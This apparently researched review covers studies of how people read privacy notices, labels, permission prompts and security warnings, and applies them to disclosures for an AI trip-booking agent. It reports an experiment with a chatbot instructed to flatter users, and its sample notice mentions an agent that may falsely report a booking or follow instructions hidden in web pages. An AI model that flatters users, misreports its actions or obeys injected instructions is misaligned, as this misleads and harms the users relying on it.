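Many Americans wrongly believe that a site with a privacy policy will keep their information from others. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018), in *Persistent Misperceptions*, compared six national surveys from 2003 to 2015 that asked about this in slightly different words. Depending on the survey, between 54% and 73% of those who gave an answer held this belief. A privacy policy only describes what the company does with personal data, which may include selling it.

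The misreading seems to have become less common since then. In the 2022 survey, 33% of people said a privacy policy means the site won't share their information without permission, 44% correctly said it does not, and 23% didn't know. Leaving out those who didn't know, as the earlier comparison did, 43% were wrong, compared with 63% in 2015. Part of the drop may come from the change in method. The 2015 survey used telephone interviews, while almost everyone in 2022 answered online, where it may be easier to admit not knowing.

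Turow told the Pew Research Center that many people look only at the label and assume that something called a privacy policy protects their privacy. That assumption is reasonable but wrong. Sites have privacy policies whether or not they sell data, so the label should not change a reader's estimate of whether a site sells it.

People also draw conclusions from what a notice leaves out. Brackin explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners expect a speaker to say as much as the occasion requires. If a policy describes collecting face scans only in a section for Illinois residents, a reader in Texas may wrongly conclude that the company doesn't collect hers, even if every sentence in the policy is true.

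Careful reading doesn't remove the problem, since specialists also disagree about what the wording means. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues found differences in interpretation large enough that policies may be misleading the public, and argued that notice and choice fails if a reasonable person cannot understand the policies. Brackin reads their results as showing that even privacy experts disagree. In *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, Bradley studied court filings by independent experts whom judges had appointed to assess whether companies could lawfully transfer customers' data, for instance in a liquidation. These experts differed on the meaning of fairly common provisions in fairly common situations, so an ordinary user who seems to misread such a provision may be reading it as some experts do.

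Clearer wording may not change what people believe they have agreed to. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from privacy policies about Facebook's use of facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some people read older versions that critics considered too vague to communicate the practice, and others read newer, explicit ones. The two groups answered alike, although there was evidence that they had read closely. Many people in both groups thought the practices highly intrusive and believed they had authorized them.

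Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the wording, while other people also rely on their experience and existing beliefs. Most people in 2016 probably had some view of how Google and Facebook treat their data. Fewer people have firm beliefs about what an agent will do with a bank card, so wording might matter more in notices about agents. But people might also carry over their beliefs about chatbots, which don't spend money.

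Readers also respond to a notice's appearance. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, reviewed the privacy notices of 191 popular websites and concluded that companies don't design them for ordinary users. In a survey of 564 internet users, a policy's design significantly affected whether people would trust a website or do business with it, perhaps more than its content did. People trusted user-friendly designs even when the practices described were highly invasive. A regulator who asks only for attractive, readable notices could therefore help the companies with the worst practices.

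### False reassurance

Misreading a privacy notice can do more harm than ignoring it, because someone who misreads it may take a risk she would otherwise have avoided. Psychologists call it the "illusion of knowing" when people think they understand something but a test shows that they don't.

A feeling of control can have a similar effect. Turow, Hennessy and Draper describe experiments from 2013 by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, who found that people shared more data when they were confident that they controlled its release and who could see it. Misplaced confidence could also distract them from later unwanted uses of the data. For example, a person who has carefully chosen which facts to put on a profile may think less about what others will do with them.

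Agents give users many such controls. A traveller who has set her email to "ask every time" may feel safe enough to connect her bank account. The setting works as described, but it covers only her email. If she would not have connected the bank account without it, the setting has increased her total risk. Nobody knows how often this happens with agents, because the 2013 experiments dealt with personal information, not delegated actions.

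False reassurance also complicates the usual advice to make notices more prominent. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent, 200 of them notice a sentence about its safeguards, and 60% of those overestimate what it promises. Then 120 people are misled and 80 are correctly informed. If larger type led 500 people to notice the sentence and the same share misread it, 300 would be misled and 200 correctly informed. Whether the change helps depends on whether the extra 120 who understand the sentence gain more than the extra 180 who misread it lose.

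### Words used to describe agents

These findings suggest how users may misread the short phrases companies use to describe agents, such as "asks before important actions" and "supervised".

| How people misread notices | "Asks before important actions" | "Supervised" |
|---|---|---|
| They take a label as a promise | The agent never does anything serious alone | Somebody competent is watching |
| They draw conclusions from silence | If it didn't ask, nothing important happened | If nobody stepped in, all went well |
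| They overlook differences in wording | A list of the actions would change expectations little | "Supervised by you" means much the same |
| They take more risks when they feel in control | They connect more accounts | They delegate longer tasks |

The word "important" leaves the user to decide what counts. The traveller might include any nonrefundable fare, while the company might mean only payments above some amount. She would then expect the agent to ask her before buying a nonrefundable ticket below that amount, but it would not.

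The word "supervised" doesn't identify the supervisor. Google's help page for auto browse gives that role to the user. A user who thinks the company or a second program is supervising has a good reason to look away, which leaves the agent running unwatched. The statement that the agent is supervised could then become false because people believed it. Of the predictions in the table, this one would worry a safety engineer most.

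Neither phrase appears in any of the surveys and experiments described above, and apparently no one has published a test of what users think they mean. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group "asks before important actions" and another group a full list of the actions the agent asks about. Both groups would then predict which of a dozen actions, such as accepting a cookie notice, booking a non-refundable room or emailing a colleague, the agent would ask about. The main measure would be how often people expect a question when the agent would go ahead without asking. If Strahilevitz and Kugler's result carries over to agents, the two groups will score about the same.

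## Layered notices, labels and plain-language versions

People rarely open privacy notices and often misread the ones they see, so regulators and researchers have tried to improve them, mostly with layered notices, standardized labels or plain-language versions. Each format is based on a different explanation of why ordinary notices fail.

A layered notice gives readers a summary first, with a link to the full text. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues credit the law firm Hunton & Williams with popularizing a version that fits on one screen under standard headings. By 2005 Microsoft, IBM and other large companies had adopted it, and privacy commissioners in EU countries supported it. In theory, readers who are short of time get the main points and those who need more follow the link, but this works only if they can tell from the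 summary that they need more.

Standardized labels are designed on the assumption that people can't find the information they need. Every company gives the same kinds of facts in the same order, as on a food nutrition panel, so readers learn the layout once and can then compare products. An early example was Privacy Finder, a search tool that produced a bulleted report on each site from its machine-readable privacy policy, a file that describes the site's practices in a format software can read.

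The premise of plain-language versions is that the text itself is too hard to read. On the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier text, experts usually recommend at least 60 to 70 for a general audience. The policies of the six companies that McDonald and colleagues studied scored between 32 and 46. For comparison, *Time* magazine scores in the low 50s and the *Harvard Law Review* in the low 30s.

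### Finding an answer in the text

McDonald and colleagues compared the formats in an online study with 749 people in the second half of 2008. Each participant saw one of 15 documents: the original policy of one of six companies, the Privacy Finder report on it, or a layered version, which the researchers had for only three of the companies. They changed every company's name to "Acme" so nobody could rely on a brand's reputation. Participants could consult the document while they answered. Each question had three answers (yes, no, or the policy does not say), so guessing would get 33% right.

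| Question | Correct answers | Average time | Knew the answer, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 91% | 2.3 minutes | 87% |
| Is there a link for leaving the marketing list? | 61% | 4.7 minutes | 42% |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 60% | 5.3 minutes | 40% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 46% | 6.7 minutes | 19% |

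The last column is not from the study. It assumes that everyone either knew the answer or picked one of the three at random, so that

share correct = share who knew + (1 − share who knew) / 3

By this estimate, fewer than one person in five worked out the telemarketing rule, after nearly seven minutes with the document.

The cookie question was easy because it used the same word as the policies, but readers had to translate the policies' wording to answer the others. One policy said that the company might give "contact information" to "trusted third parties" who would provide information on products and services. To answer the email question, a reader had to realize that contact information includes an email address, that the third parties are other companies, and that the information on products and services is advertising.

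The standardized report helped most on questions that companies had to answer directly. Privacy Finder required a yes or no on telemarketing, and 61% of its readers got that question right, compared with 39% of people who had the original policies. On email sharing, where the report used phrases that also needed interpretation, format made no significant difference. Companies could still add their own text. Walmart and the publisher O'Reilly had identical practices on marketing lists, but 79% of readers found the link in O'Reilly's report, which had an extra one at the very end, compared with 51% for Walmart's.

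Cranor's group at Carnegie Mellon then designed a privacy label modelled on the nutrition panel. In an online study of 789 people, the label and two shorter variants significantly improved readers' accuracy, speed and enjoyment compared with full and layered policies. Apple has required privacy labels on new and updated iPhone apps since December 2020, but the labels' confusing terms and layout have limited their use. When researchers rearranged the information as a colour-coded grid, 200 test participants answered questions better and faster than with Apple's design, so labels need testing as much as the policies they replace.

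### What readers miss below the first layer

Layered notices did worst on questions the summary did not answer. The table below covers the three companies for which McDonald and colleagues had all three formats.

| Question | Company | Original policy | Privacy Finder | Layered notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Microsoft | 96% | 98% | 86% |
| | IBM | 86% | 91% | 69% |
| | O'Reilly | 100% | 94% | 80% |
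| Link for leaving the marketing list | Microsoft | 33% | 91% | 18% |
| | IBM | 29% | 71% | 19% |
| | O'Reilly | 93% | 79% | 92% |
| Telemarketing | Microsoft | 41% | 67% | 16% |
| | IBM | 42% | 82% | 33% |
| | O'Reilly | 26% | 55% | 34% |

O'Reilly's first layer contained the text about leaving the marketing list, and 92% of readers got that question right. Microsoft's offered a link called "Web form" without explaining what the form did, and 18% got it right. IBM's first layer mentioned that users could turn off cookies in their browser but didn't actually state that the site used them, so readers had to infer it or open the full policy. (The IBM figures for the marketing-list question are not strictly comparable. The Privacy Finder report had such a link and the other two versions had none, so the right answer differed.)

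Readers of layered notices finished sooner, averaging 5.7 minutes on the telemarketing question against 8.2 minutes for readers of the original policies. But only 28% of them answered it correctly, which is worse than guessing. McDonald and colleagues inferred that few had gone on to the full text. The accuracy gap on telemarketing is less secure, because this is the only question where counting "does not say" as correct changes whether the formats differ significantly. That answer would be an understandable mistake for someone who read only the summary.

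Despite their lower accuracy, people with layered notices were more likely to agree that their policy was easier to understand than most (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for both other formats), so a company that asked customers whether they liked its layered notice would probably keep it.

The UK's Behavioural Insights Team, which runs experiments on public policy, listed layering among the promising techniques in *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a literature review for the British government. The companion report, *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), describes six online experiments with 7,953 people. The researchers told participants that questions would follow and paid them about 10p for each correct answer, which made the experiments more likely to find a benefit.

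One experiment used a fictitious site that compares pet insurance. Some participants saw the main privacy points as a paragraph, and others saw a layered version with seven headings that opened when clicked. Participants who saw the layered version scored 4.2% lower, a difference small enough to be chance, and needed seven clicks to see what the others saw at once. Even participants paid for correct answers did no better with the layered version.

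In another experiment, participants read the terms of a mobile phone contract, some with a seven-point summary table at the top. The table raised scores by 7.3% on the five questions it answered and lowered them by 6.9% on the three it didn't. It also made participants more confident that they understood the terms and more trusting of the company.

These two percentages give a rough test of whether a summary is worth having. Suppose they apply equally to every fact, and that s is the share of the total stakes (the losses that users could avoid by knowing the facts) covered by the summary. The summary helps on balance if

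7.3 × s > 6.9 × (1 − s)

which means that s must be above about 49%. A summary that covers five minor facts and omits the one that could empty a bank account would leave readers worse off, and more confident.

In an experiment with the terms for buying a T-shirt, a summary of four key terms raised the average score from 3.4 to 4.6 correct answers out of eight, and participants did no worse on the terms it left out. Refund rules for a T-shirt are simpler than the phone contract, which the researchers noted was among the most complicated texts they used.

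### Shorter and plainer wording

Plain wording seems the safest improvement, since it hides nothing, but its effects in these studies are surprisingly small. McDonald and colleagues found no pattern linking a policy's readability to how accurately people answered questions about it. On email sharing, readers of the hardest policy (Disney's, 6,329 words) got 64% right, and readers of the easiest (O'Reilly's, 928 words) got 55%. But all six policies were hard by ordinary standards, so the study couldn't show how well people would understand a really easy one.

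The Behavioural Insights Team also tested larger changes. Cutting the phone contract from 1,440 words to 700 made no significant difference to scores, but it reduced the reading time from about five and a half minutes to three. Rewriting a room-rental site's terms from a first-year college reading level to about a ninth-grade American level also made no difference overall. People with few or no school qualifications scored 16.9% higher with the easier text, but this may be chance, because the researchers looked for the effect only after seeing the main results, and it disappeared when they included people with A-levels.

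Concrete examples helped a little. Participants who saw worked scenarios of the room-rental terms did 9.6% better on the questions the scenarios covered. A few pictures also helped, such as four icons next to the T-shirt terms, but icons scattered through a 1,900-word social media policy lowered scores by 7.7%. The researchers suspected that participants were already overloaded and the icons made it worse.

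Ben-Shahar, co-author of *More Than You Wanted to Know*, and his colleague Adam Chilton tested the drafting advice. According to the University of Chicago Law School, they worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with Ben-Shahar's published opinions, so they circulated the paper with the study design before collecting any data.

In one experiment, researchers ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, each respondent saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of a privacy notice. All six described the same policy, under which the researchers would sell the answers, pass them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. The versions ranged from following all of the recommended practices (clear titles, concrete examples, active verbs, an easy font) to following none.

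In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) report that simplified privacy notices had "little or no effect" on what respondents understood, what they revealed or what rights they expected. Both respondents who saw the notice and those who saw a blank screen were pleased with what they saw.

### Putting the text in front of people

Better wording helps only people who see it. In another experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, 16% of participants opened a shop's privacy policy when the button had an ordinary invitation. A "5 min read" tag raised this to 33%, and a warning that it was their last chance to read the policy raised it to about 23%. The researchers had feared that the time estimate would put people off, and they don't know what effect a "15 min read" tag would have.

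Even the 16% is probably far above the rate in real shops, because participants knew there would be paid questions about the material. In records of real software shoppers, one or two in 1,000 opened the licence. If the tag also doubled that rate, it would add one or two readers per 1,000.

In *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) tested a privacy notice without signalling to participants that reading it mattered. They asked 2,274 members of a German survey panel to try out a new fitness app and give feedback. The app was a mock-up, and its privacy notice described four practices in about 55 words. Some participants had to click a link to see the notice, others saw it on a separate screen, and a third group saw one sentence of it at the bottom of each of the four screens describing the app's features. Afterwards everyone answered eight questions about the practices, including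 a control group that had seen no notice and had to guess.

| Where the notice appeared | Extra correct answers, compared with guessing |
|---|---|
| Behind a link | 0.09 |
| One sentence on each feature screen | 1.10 |
| On a screen of its own | 2.24 |

Only 16 of the 652 people who had the link clicked it. The researchers had expected the sentences on the feature screens to work best because each sat beside the function it described. But people spent two or three seconds on those sentences and about eight to 11 seconds on the separate screen, which would take around 12 seconds to read in full. Interrupting people worked better than placing the text in context. This result concerns where a notice appears, not what happens when it comes just before a risky step.

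Even with the separate screen, people did not learn most of the facts. People who guessed got one to three of the eight questions right, depending on the practices, which left room for about six more correct answers on average. The separate screen added 2.24, a little under two-fifths of that.

Half of the notices described friendly practices, such as keeping location data encrypted on the phone. The others described intrusive ones, such as recording through the microphone after the user closed the app. People remembered the intrusive practices better. The control group's guesses matched the friendly practices 2.8 times out of eight and the intrusive ones 1.35 times, while random choice would give 1.6. This suggests that people expected an app to behave well, so they learned little from a friendly notice and were surprised by an intrusive one.

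### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what participants thought they were doing.

| Study | What participants expected | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | Questions about a document they could consult | Format | Faster answers, but less accurate with layers |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Paid questions about what they had seen | Summaries, wording, invitations | Gains mainly on the facts a summary listed |
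| Ben-Shahar and Chilton | A survey about sexual health | Wording and layout | Little or no effect |
| Ebert and colleagues | A trial of an app | Placement and content | Better recall on a separate screen |

Studies that tell participants to expect questions overstate how many people a better format would inform in ordinary life, because people who expect questions will look at almost any text. If two shoppers in 1,000 open a document and a better format raises their accuracy from 39% to 61%, it informs 0.44 more people per 1,000. Ebert and colleagues moved 55 words from behind a link to a separate screen. The effect was large, even though the wording stayed the same, because more people noticed the text.

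The effect of a notice also depends on the outcome measured, since remembering a practice is easier than acting on it. People who saw the intrusive notice on its own screen became less willing to use the fitness app, by about one point on a six-point scale, but they never had to hand over any data. In Ben-Shahar and Chilton's survey, no version of the notice made people more likely to refuse to answer, which would have been the cautious choice.

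Surprise alone can't explain the good results with the fitness app, because a plan to sell people's sexual histories to insurers is at least as surprising. The survey respondents may have clicked past the notice, or read it and not believed it. They may also have felt committed because they had already agreed to take part. People in the fitness trial were only looking around the app, with no other task to finish. Someone who has just asked an AI agent to book a trip she needs is probably more like the survey respondents, which suggests that a notice shown then will change few decisions, even if people remember it.

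### Labels and summaries for AI products

Several designers have made labels for AI, and *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes two of them. AI Nutrition Facts lists the type of model, how the service uses and keeps data, and whether a human oversees it. The Open Ethics Label borrows from the energy labels on appliances. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about prototype labels with a colour-coded scale. Interviewees called the labels consumer-friendly but disagreed about whom they were for, and some doubted that a model's measured performance reflects the experience of using it. None of this work tests whether labels change users' behaviour.

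Two relevant experiments from 2026 used chatbots rather than agents that act for users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the chat throughout, stating only that the chatbot was AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users when they were wrong, and a third group's also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. A control group had no banner.

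The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they found it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change whether people thought they had been in the right or meant to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give a false sense of protection, and ask whether warnings that AI makes mistakes have the same limit. If they do, users might report less trust in an agent after a warning but keep delegating the same tasks to it.

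*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People who learned that a chatbot was trying to persuade them on a policy question were less persuaded by it. The difference may be because readers can discount an argument about public policy more easily than flattery about themselves, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues suggest about sycophancy. The warning also gave people new information, whereas a label identifying the chatbot as AI could have added little, since 98% of participants who saw no label already knew.

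The same experiment shows that asking people whether they remember a label can overstate how many noticed it. At the end, 79.1% of those who had seen the notice about persuasion remembered it, but 29.5% of the control group remembered an AI label that nobody had shown them. If false memories of the persuasion notice were equally common, the share who really remembered it would be (79.1 − 29.5) / (100 − 29.5), or about 70%.

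Research on disclosure by agents has so far examined the texts rather than their readers. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) looks at skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to teach an agent a task, such as checking code for security flaws. Each skill has a file that instructs the agent, and people read the same file to decide whether to install the skill. Wen searched 878 cybersecurity skill files for four kinds of wording.

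| What the file gives the reader | Share of files |
|---|---|
| What the skill needs to work, such as data or tools | 92.1% |
| What result it produces | 63.0% |
| Where it stops working or doesn't apply | 51.4% |
| An example of a task or result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If authors had included each element independently, about 50 files would have had all four, but only 20 did. So authors who included one element often left out another. Wen detected the elements by their wording and didn't check the results by hand, so the percentages are approximate, and a file that mentions its limits may not describe them well. Wen also didn't test whether files with all four elements help users predict what a skill will do. By Wen's count, nearly half of these descriptions mentioned no limits, and a reader who expects software to behave well may assume there are none.

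### A 50-word notice for the trip-booking agent

The company behind the traveller's agent could apply these findings by putting about 50 words on a screen of their own before her first task. Suppose its agent pays with her saved card and does not ask first. The notice might read:

> This agent can spend money on your saved card without asking you. You cannot cancel some bookings. It accepts sellers' terms for you and gives your phone number to websites it chooses. It may book the wrong day or report a booking it never made. You can switch off payments in Settings.

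To choose these facts from the dozens available, the company could rank each one by

share of users who would guess wrong × share of those who would change something if told × loss they would avoid

Suppose half of users assume that the agent asks before paying, half of those would switch off payments if they knew it didn't, and doing so would save each of them £9 a year on average. Telling users this is then worth £2.25 a year per user who takes it in. Suppose 80% are wrong about how long the company keeps its logs, but only 5% of those would act on the correct information, saving £2 each. That fact is worth 8p per user, so it belongs in the full text. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is worth almost nothing because nearly everyone has already guessed it.

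Each sentence corrects an assumption that users would probably make without it.

| Fact in the notice | What a reader would probably assume if it were missing |
|---|---|
| It pays without asking | Nothing leaves her account until she confirms, as at an online checkout |
| She cannot cancel some bookings | A wrong booking costs only the time to undo it |
| It accepts sellers' conditions | Nobody has agreed to anything on her behalf |
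| It gives out her phone number | Her details stay with the company that makes the agent |
| It may report a booking it never made | A confirmation from the agent means that she has a seat |
| She can switch off payments | The risk comes with the product |

The notice omits other facts that matter, and the results for layered notices suggest that few users will look for them. In the fitness trial, people without information guessed that the app behaved well. Users of the agent would probably make the same guess about it.

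| Left out of the notice | What a reader would probably infer |
|---|---|
| The agent can email people in her name | It makes bookings and does nothing else |
| It searches her whole inbox for the meeting's address | It reads only messages about the trip |
| It may follow instructions hidden in a web page | It takes orders only from her |
| The terms make her responsible for what it buys | The company refunds the agent's mistakes |
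| An update can change how it behaves | The notice will still be true next month |

The first omission is the most serious because a notice that lists what the agent does with money, conditions and phone numbers looks complete. The company could add the seven-word sentence "It can also send emails as you". But there is a similar case for including each of the other four omissions, and a notice with all of them would run to about 100 words and take over 20 seconds to read. People in the fitness trial spent eight to 11 seconds on a separate screen. They would probably stop halfway through the longer notice, so what they learned would depend on the order of its sentences.

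A closing line such as "This list is not complete" might discourage false inferences, though nobody seems to have tested one, and readers still wouldn't know what is missing. A company can shorten the list more reliably by changing the agent. If the agent always asked for confirmation before paying, users who assumed that it did would be right, and the company could replace the first sentence with the one about emails.

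## Warnings shown at the moment of decision

The company behind the traveller's agent could show its sentence about her card just before the agent uses the card. Designers call this a just-in-time warning. People tend to forget a notice that comes too early, as Balebako found with app privacy notices, but they don't have to remember a just-in-time warning. It can also include facts that nobody knew at sign-up, such as which sites will get the traveller's phone number.

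A warning at the moment of decision interrupts the user while she is trying to do something else. *Stop Annoying Me!*, by Micallef, Just and colleagues, starts from the observation that people find privacy prompts on phones annoying. A warning before payment also appears at every payment, whereas a sign-up notice appears only once.

### Phone permissions

In early versions of Android, Google's operating system for phones, a user who pressed "Download" saw a second page before installation, listing the permissions the app wanted, such as reading text messages or using the internet. She could accept the whole list or cancel.

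In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online. They also watched 25 others in a coffee shop install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. In both groups, 17% looked at the list of permissions. Of the 24 people in the coffee shop who had installed apps on their own before, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of the ten who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed such a list, and one woman had gradually stopped worrying about location requests because so many apps made them.

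The permission list appeared after the user had already searched, compared apps and pressed "Download", so it mostly offered her a chance to undo a choice. Bugiel (2026) reports something similar from interviews with 19 American Android users, who formed their permission decisions while finding and choosing an app, well before any request appeared.

Few people in the survey understood the list. Each answered three questions about what particular permissions allow, and 3% got all three right. People who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation got 30% of their answers right, compared with 19% for the rest. If 17% of people look at permissions and understand 30% of what they see, people see and fully understand a given permission in about 5% of cases. But an answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included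 at least one correct option.

The layout may have caused some of the mistakes. Android put the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", which was in much larger type than the permission itself. In the survey, 35% of people correctly said that the permission let an app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

People did better with an app they already used. In the coffee shop, 24% could explain such an app's permissions competently, if imperfectly, and most of them also knew about the list. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect everyone else through user reviews, which 71% of the survey group had read before their last installation. The informed-minority argument is more promising here than for contract terms, because one reviewer who spots a suspicious permission can warn thousands of buyers.

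Since version 6.0, Android has asked for the most sensitive permissions one at a time, while the app is running. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded how people responded to these requests for 30 days on the phones of 1,719 people in ten countries and territories. Their software logged 36,152 decisions and followed about 30% of them with a short survey. People refused 16.7% of the requests overall, with refusal rates ranging from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone.

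People refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, but only 12.2% of those they had. Asking after installation seems to have helped people expect the requests, because they were poor at predicting what an app would ask for when they installed it. In 1,233 of the 4,892 cases where Cao and colleagues measured expectations twice, people did not expect the request at installation but did when it came. People's reasons for their decisions were also mostly about the task. The most common reason for agreeing was wanting a feature that needed the permission, and the most common reason for refusing was that they could always agree later. After 24% of the approvals, people said they would rather have agreed only temporarily. Android has since added a one-time option for location, camera and microphone.

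It is harder to tell whether explanations help. About 15% of the apps gave a reason before at least one request. People refused 7.1% of the requests that came with a reason and 15.4% of those that didn't, but this difference may be an artefact of the counting. Some apps put a "Not now" button on the explanation itself. If the user pressed it, the app never made the official request, and the refusal went uncounted. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in the English messages alone. Adding them to the 1,804 explanations that did lead to an official decision would raise the refusal rate for explained requests from 7.1% to about 28%. That figure isn't reliable either, because one person may have dismissed the same message many times.

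A persuasive explanation may also be false, since the app's developer writes it and wants the user to agree. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that found that a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect.

### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymized reports from Chrome and Firefox to measure how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings. Security experts had long assumed that people ignore warnings, because volunteers in laboratories usually did. In one of those laboratory experiments, however, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. The table shows how often people in the browser data clicked through a warning to the site.

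| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection (the browser cannot confirm that the connection is secure) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings rely on Google's list of dangerous sites, which is almost always right. Connection warnings are much less reliable. Someone intercepting the traffic can set one off, but so can an expired certificate, a wrong clock on the user's computer or the login page of a hotel's wi-fi, and the browser usually can't tell which is the cause.

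The two browsers' rates for connection warnings are not directly comparable. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned her on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Her clickthrough rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their connection failed a check, which removed cases where people would probably have been careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

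Chrome users were quickest to dismiss the error they saw most often. Certificates from issuers the browser didn't trust caused 56% of connection warnings. People clicked through 82% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the less common warnings about expired certificates, half of them within 2.7 seconds. This fits the idea that repetition reduces attention, though someone who meets the same error on the same familiar site has good reason to be quick. People rarely looked for more information, pressing Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of connection warnings.

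Google then tried to improve the warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, shortened the text, removed technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing to the site behind the word "Advanced". They tested the changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings for each design.

| Version of the warning | Users who stayed away from the site |
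|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised the share of people who stayed away by 1.2 points, and the new design raised it by another 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the gain.

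The new warning text hardly improved understanding. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about it and four browsers' existing warnings. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49% chose the correct answer, about the rate expected from guessing, and fewer did with the other texts. Asked which information was at risk on a bank's website, most people picked "all of the above", which included the documents on their own computer. They did realize that an attack was more likely to be real on a banking site than on a film site.

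Whether 62% is a good result depends on how many warnings are real. Suppose that 1% are, and that people react to real and false ones alike. Of 1,000 warnings, ten would signal an attack, and the redesign would protect two or three more users. It would also turn about 250 more people away from harmless sites. Felt and colleagues couldn't calculate this trade-off because they could not tell which warnings were real. Browser makers also have a commercial reason to care about the people they turn away. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019), on the redesign of Firefox's warnings, lists safety as a goal alongside the business goal of keeping those users from switching to another browser.

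### How repetition wears out a warning

Habituation is the fall in attention to a message that comes from seeing it repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from the 1970s. When people first see something, the brain forms a model of it. The brain then unconsciously compares what they see later with that model and responds less if the two match. Attention returns when they don't match. It also returns after a break, because the model fades. On this account, a person can habituate to a warning even if she intends to read it.

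Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept dropping after that. Vance and colleagues then scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for a five-day working week, showing them 160 images of warnings a day mixed with pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze came to rest on an image, and the average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

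Half of the warnings were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed from one showing to the next. A warning might have a symbol or a red background, or it might jiggle or grow. Attention to these warnings fell more slowly than attention to the others.

People don't see 160 warnings a day in ordinary life, so the team ran a second experiment on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The students were told not to install apps that requested any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or deleting photos, and had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. They saw about five permission warnings each weekday, and roughly a third of these listed a forbidden permission. At first the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings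 always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%.

Everyone had passed the quiz, so poor understanding can't explain this decline. The 21-point gap between the two groups probably comes from the warnings' appearance. The students may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, but both groups could learn that, so it doesn't explain the gap.

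The researchers' statistical model gives the speed of the decline. Leaving aside recovery after a rest, and for warnings that always look the same,

odds of rejecting a forbidden app ≈ 8 × e^(−0.027 × warnings seen so far)

The odds that a student stops at a dangerous warning halve with every 26 warnings seen, or about every five and a half working days at the students' pace. The formula gives a 54% chance of stopping after 71 warnings, the average number over the three weeks, close to the 55% the researchers observed. If the warnings vary in appearance, the odds halve every 58 warnings. The formula counts harmless warnings too, so each needless one makes the user a little less likely to stop at the next dangerous one.

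Students whose warnings varied in appearance still became less careful, and the experiment lasted only three weeks. Varied warnings may also be easier for criminals to imitate, since users never learn what the real one looks like.

Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different action. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis in which Android users received about 26 notifications a day on average, so people may pay less attention to a new warning even the first time they see it.

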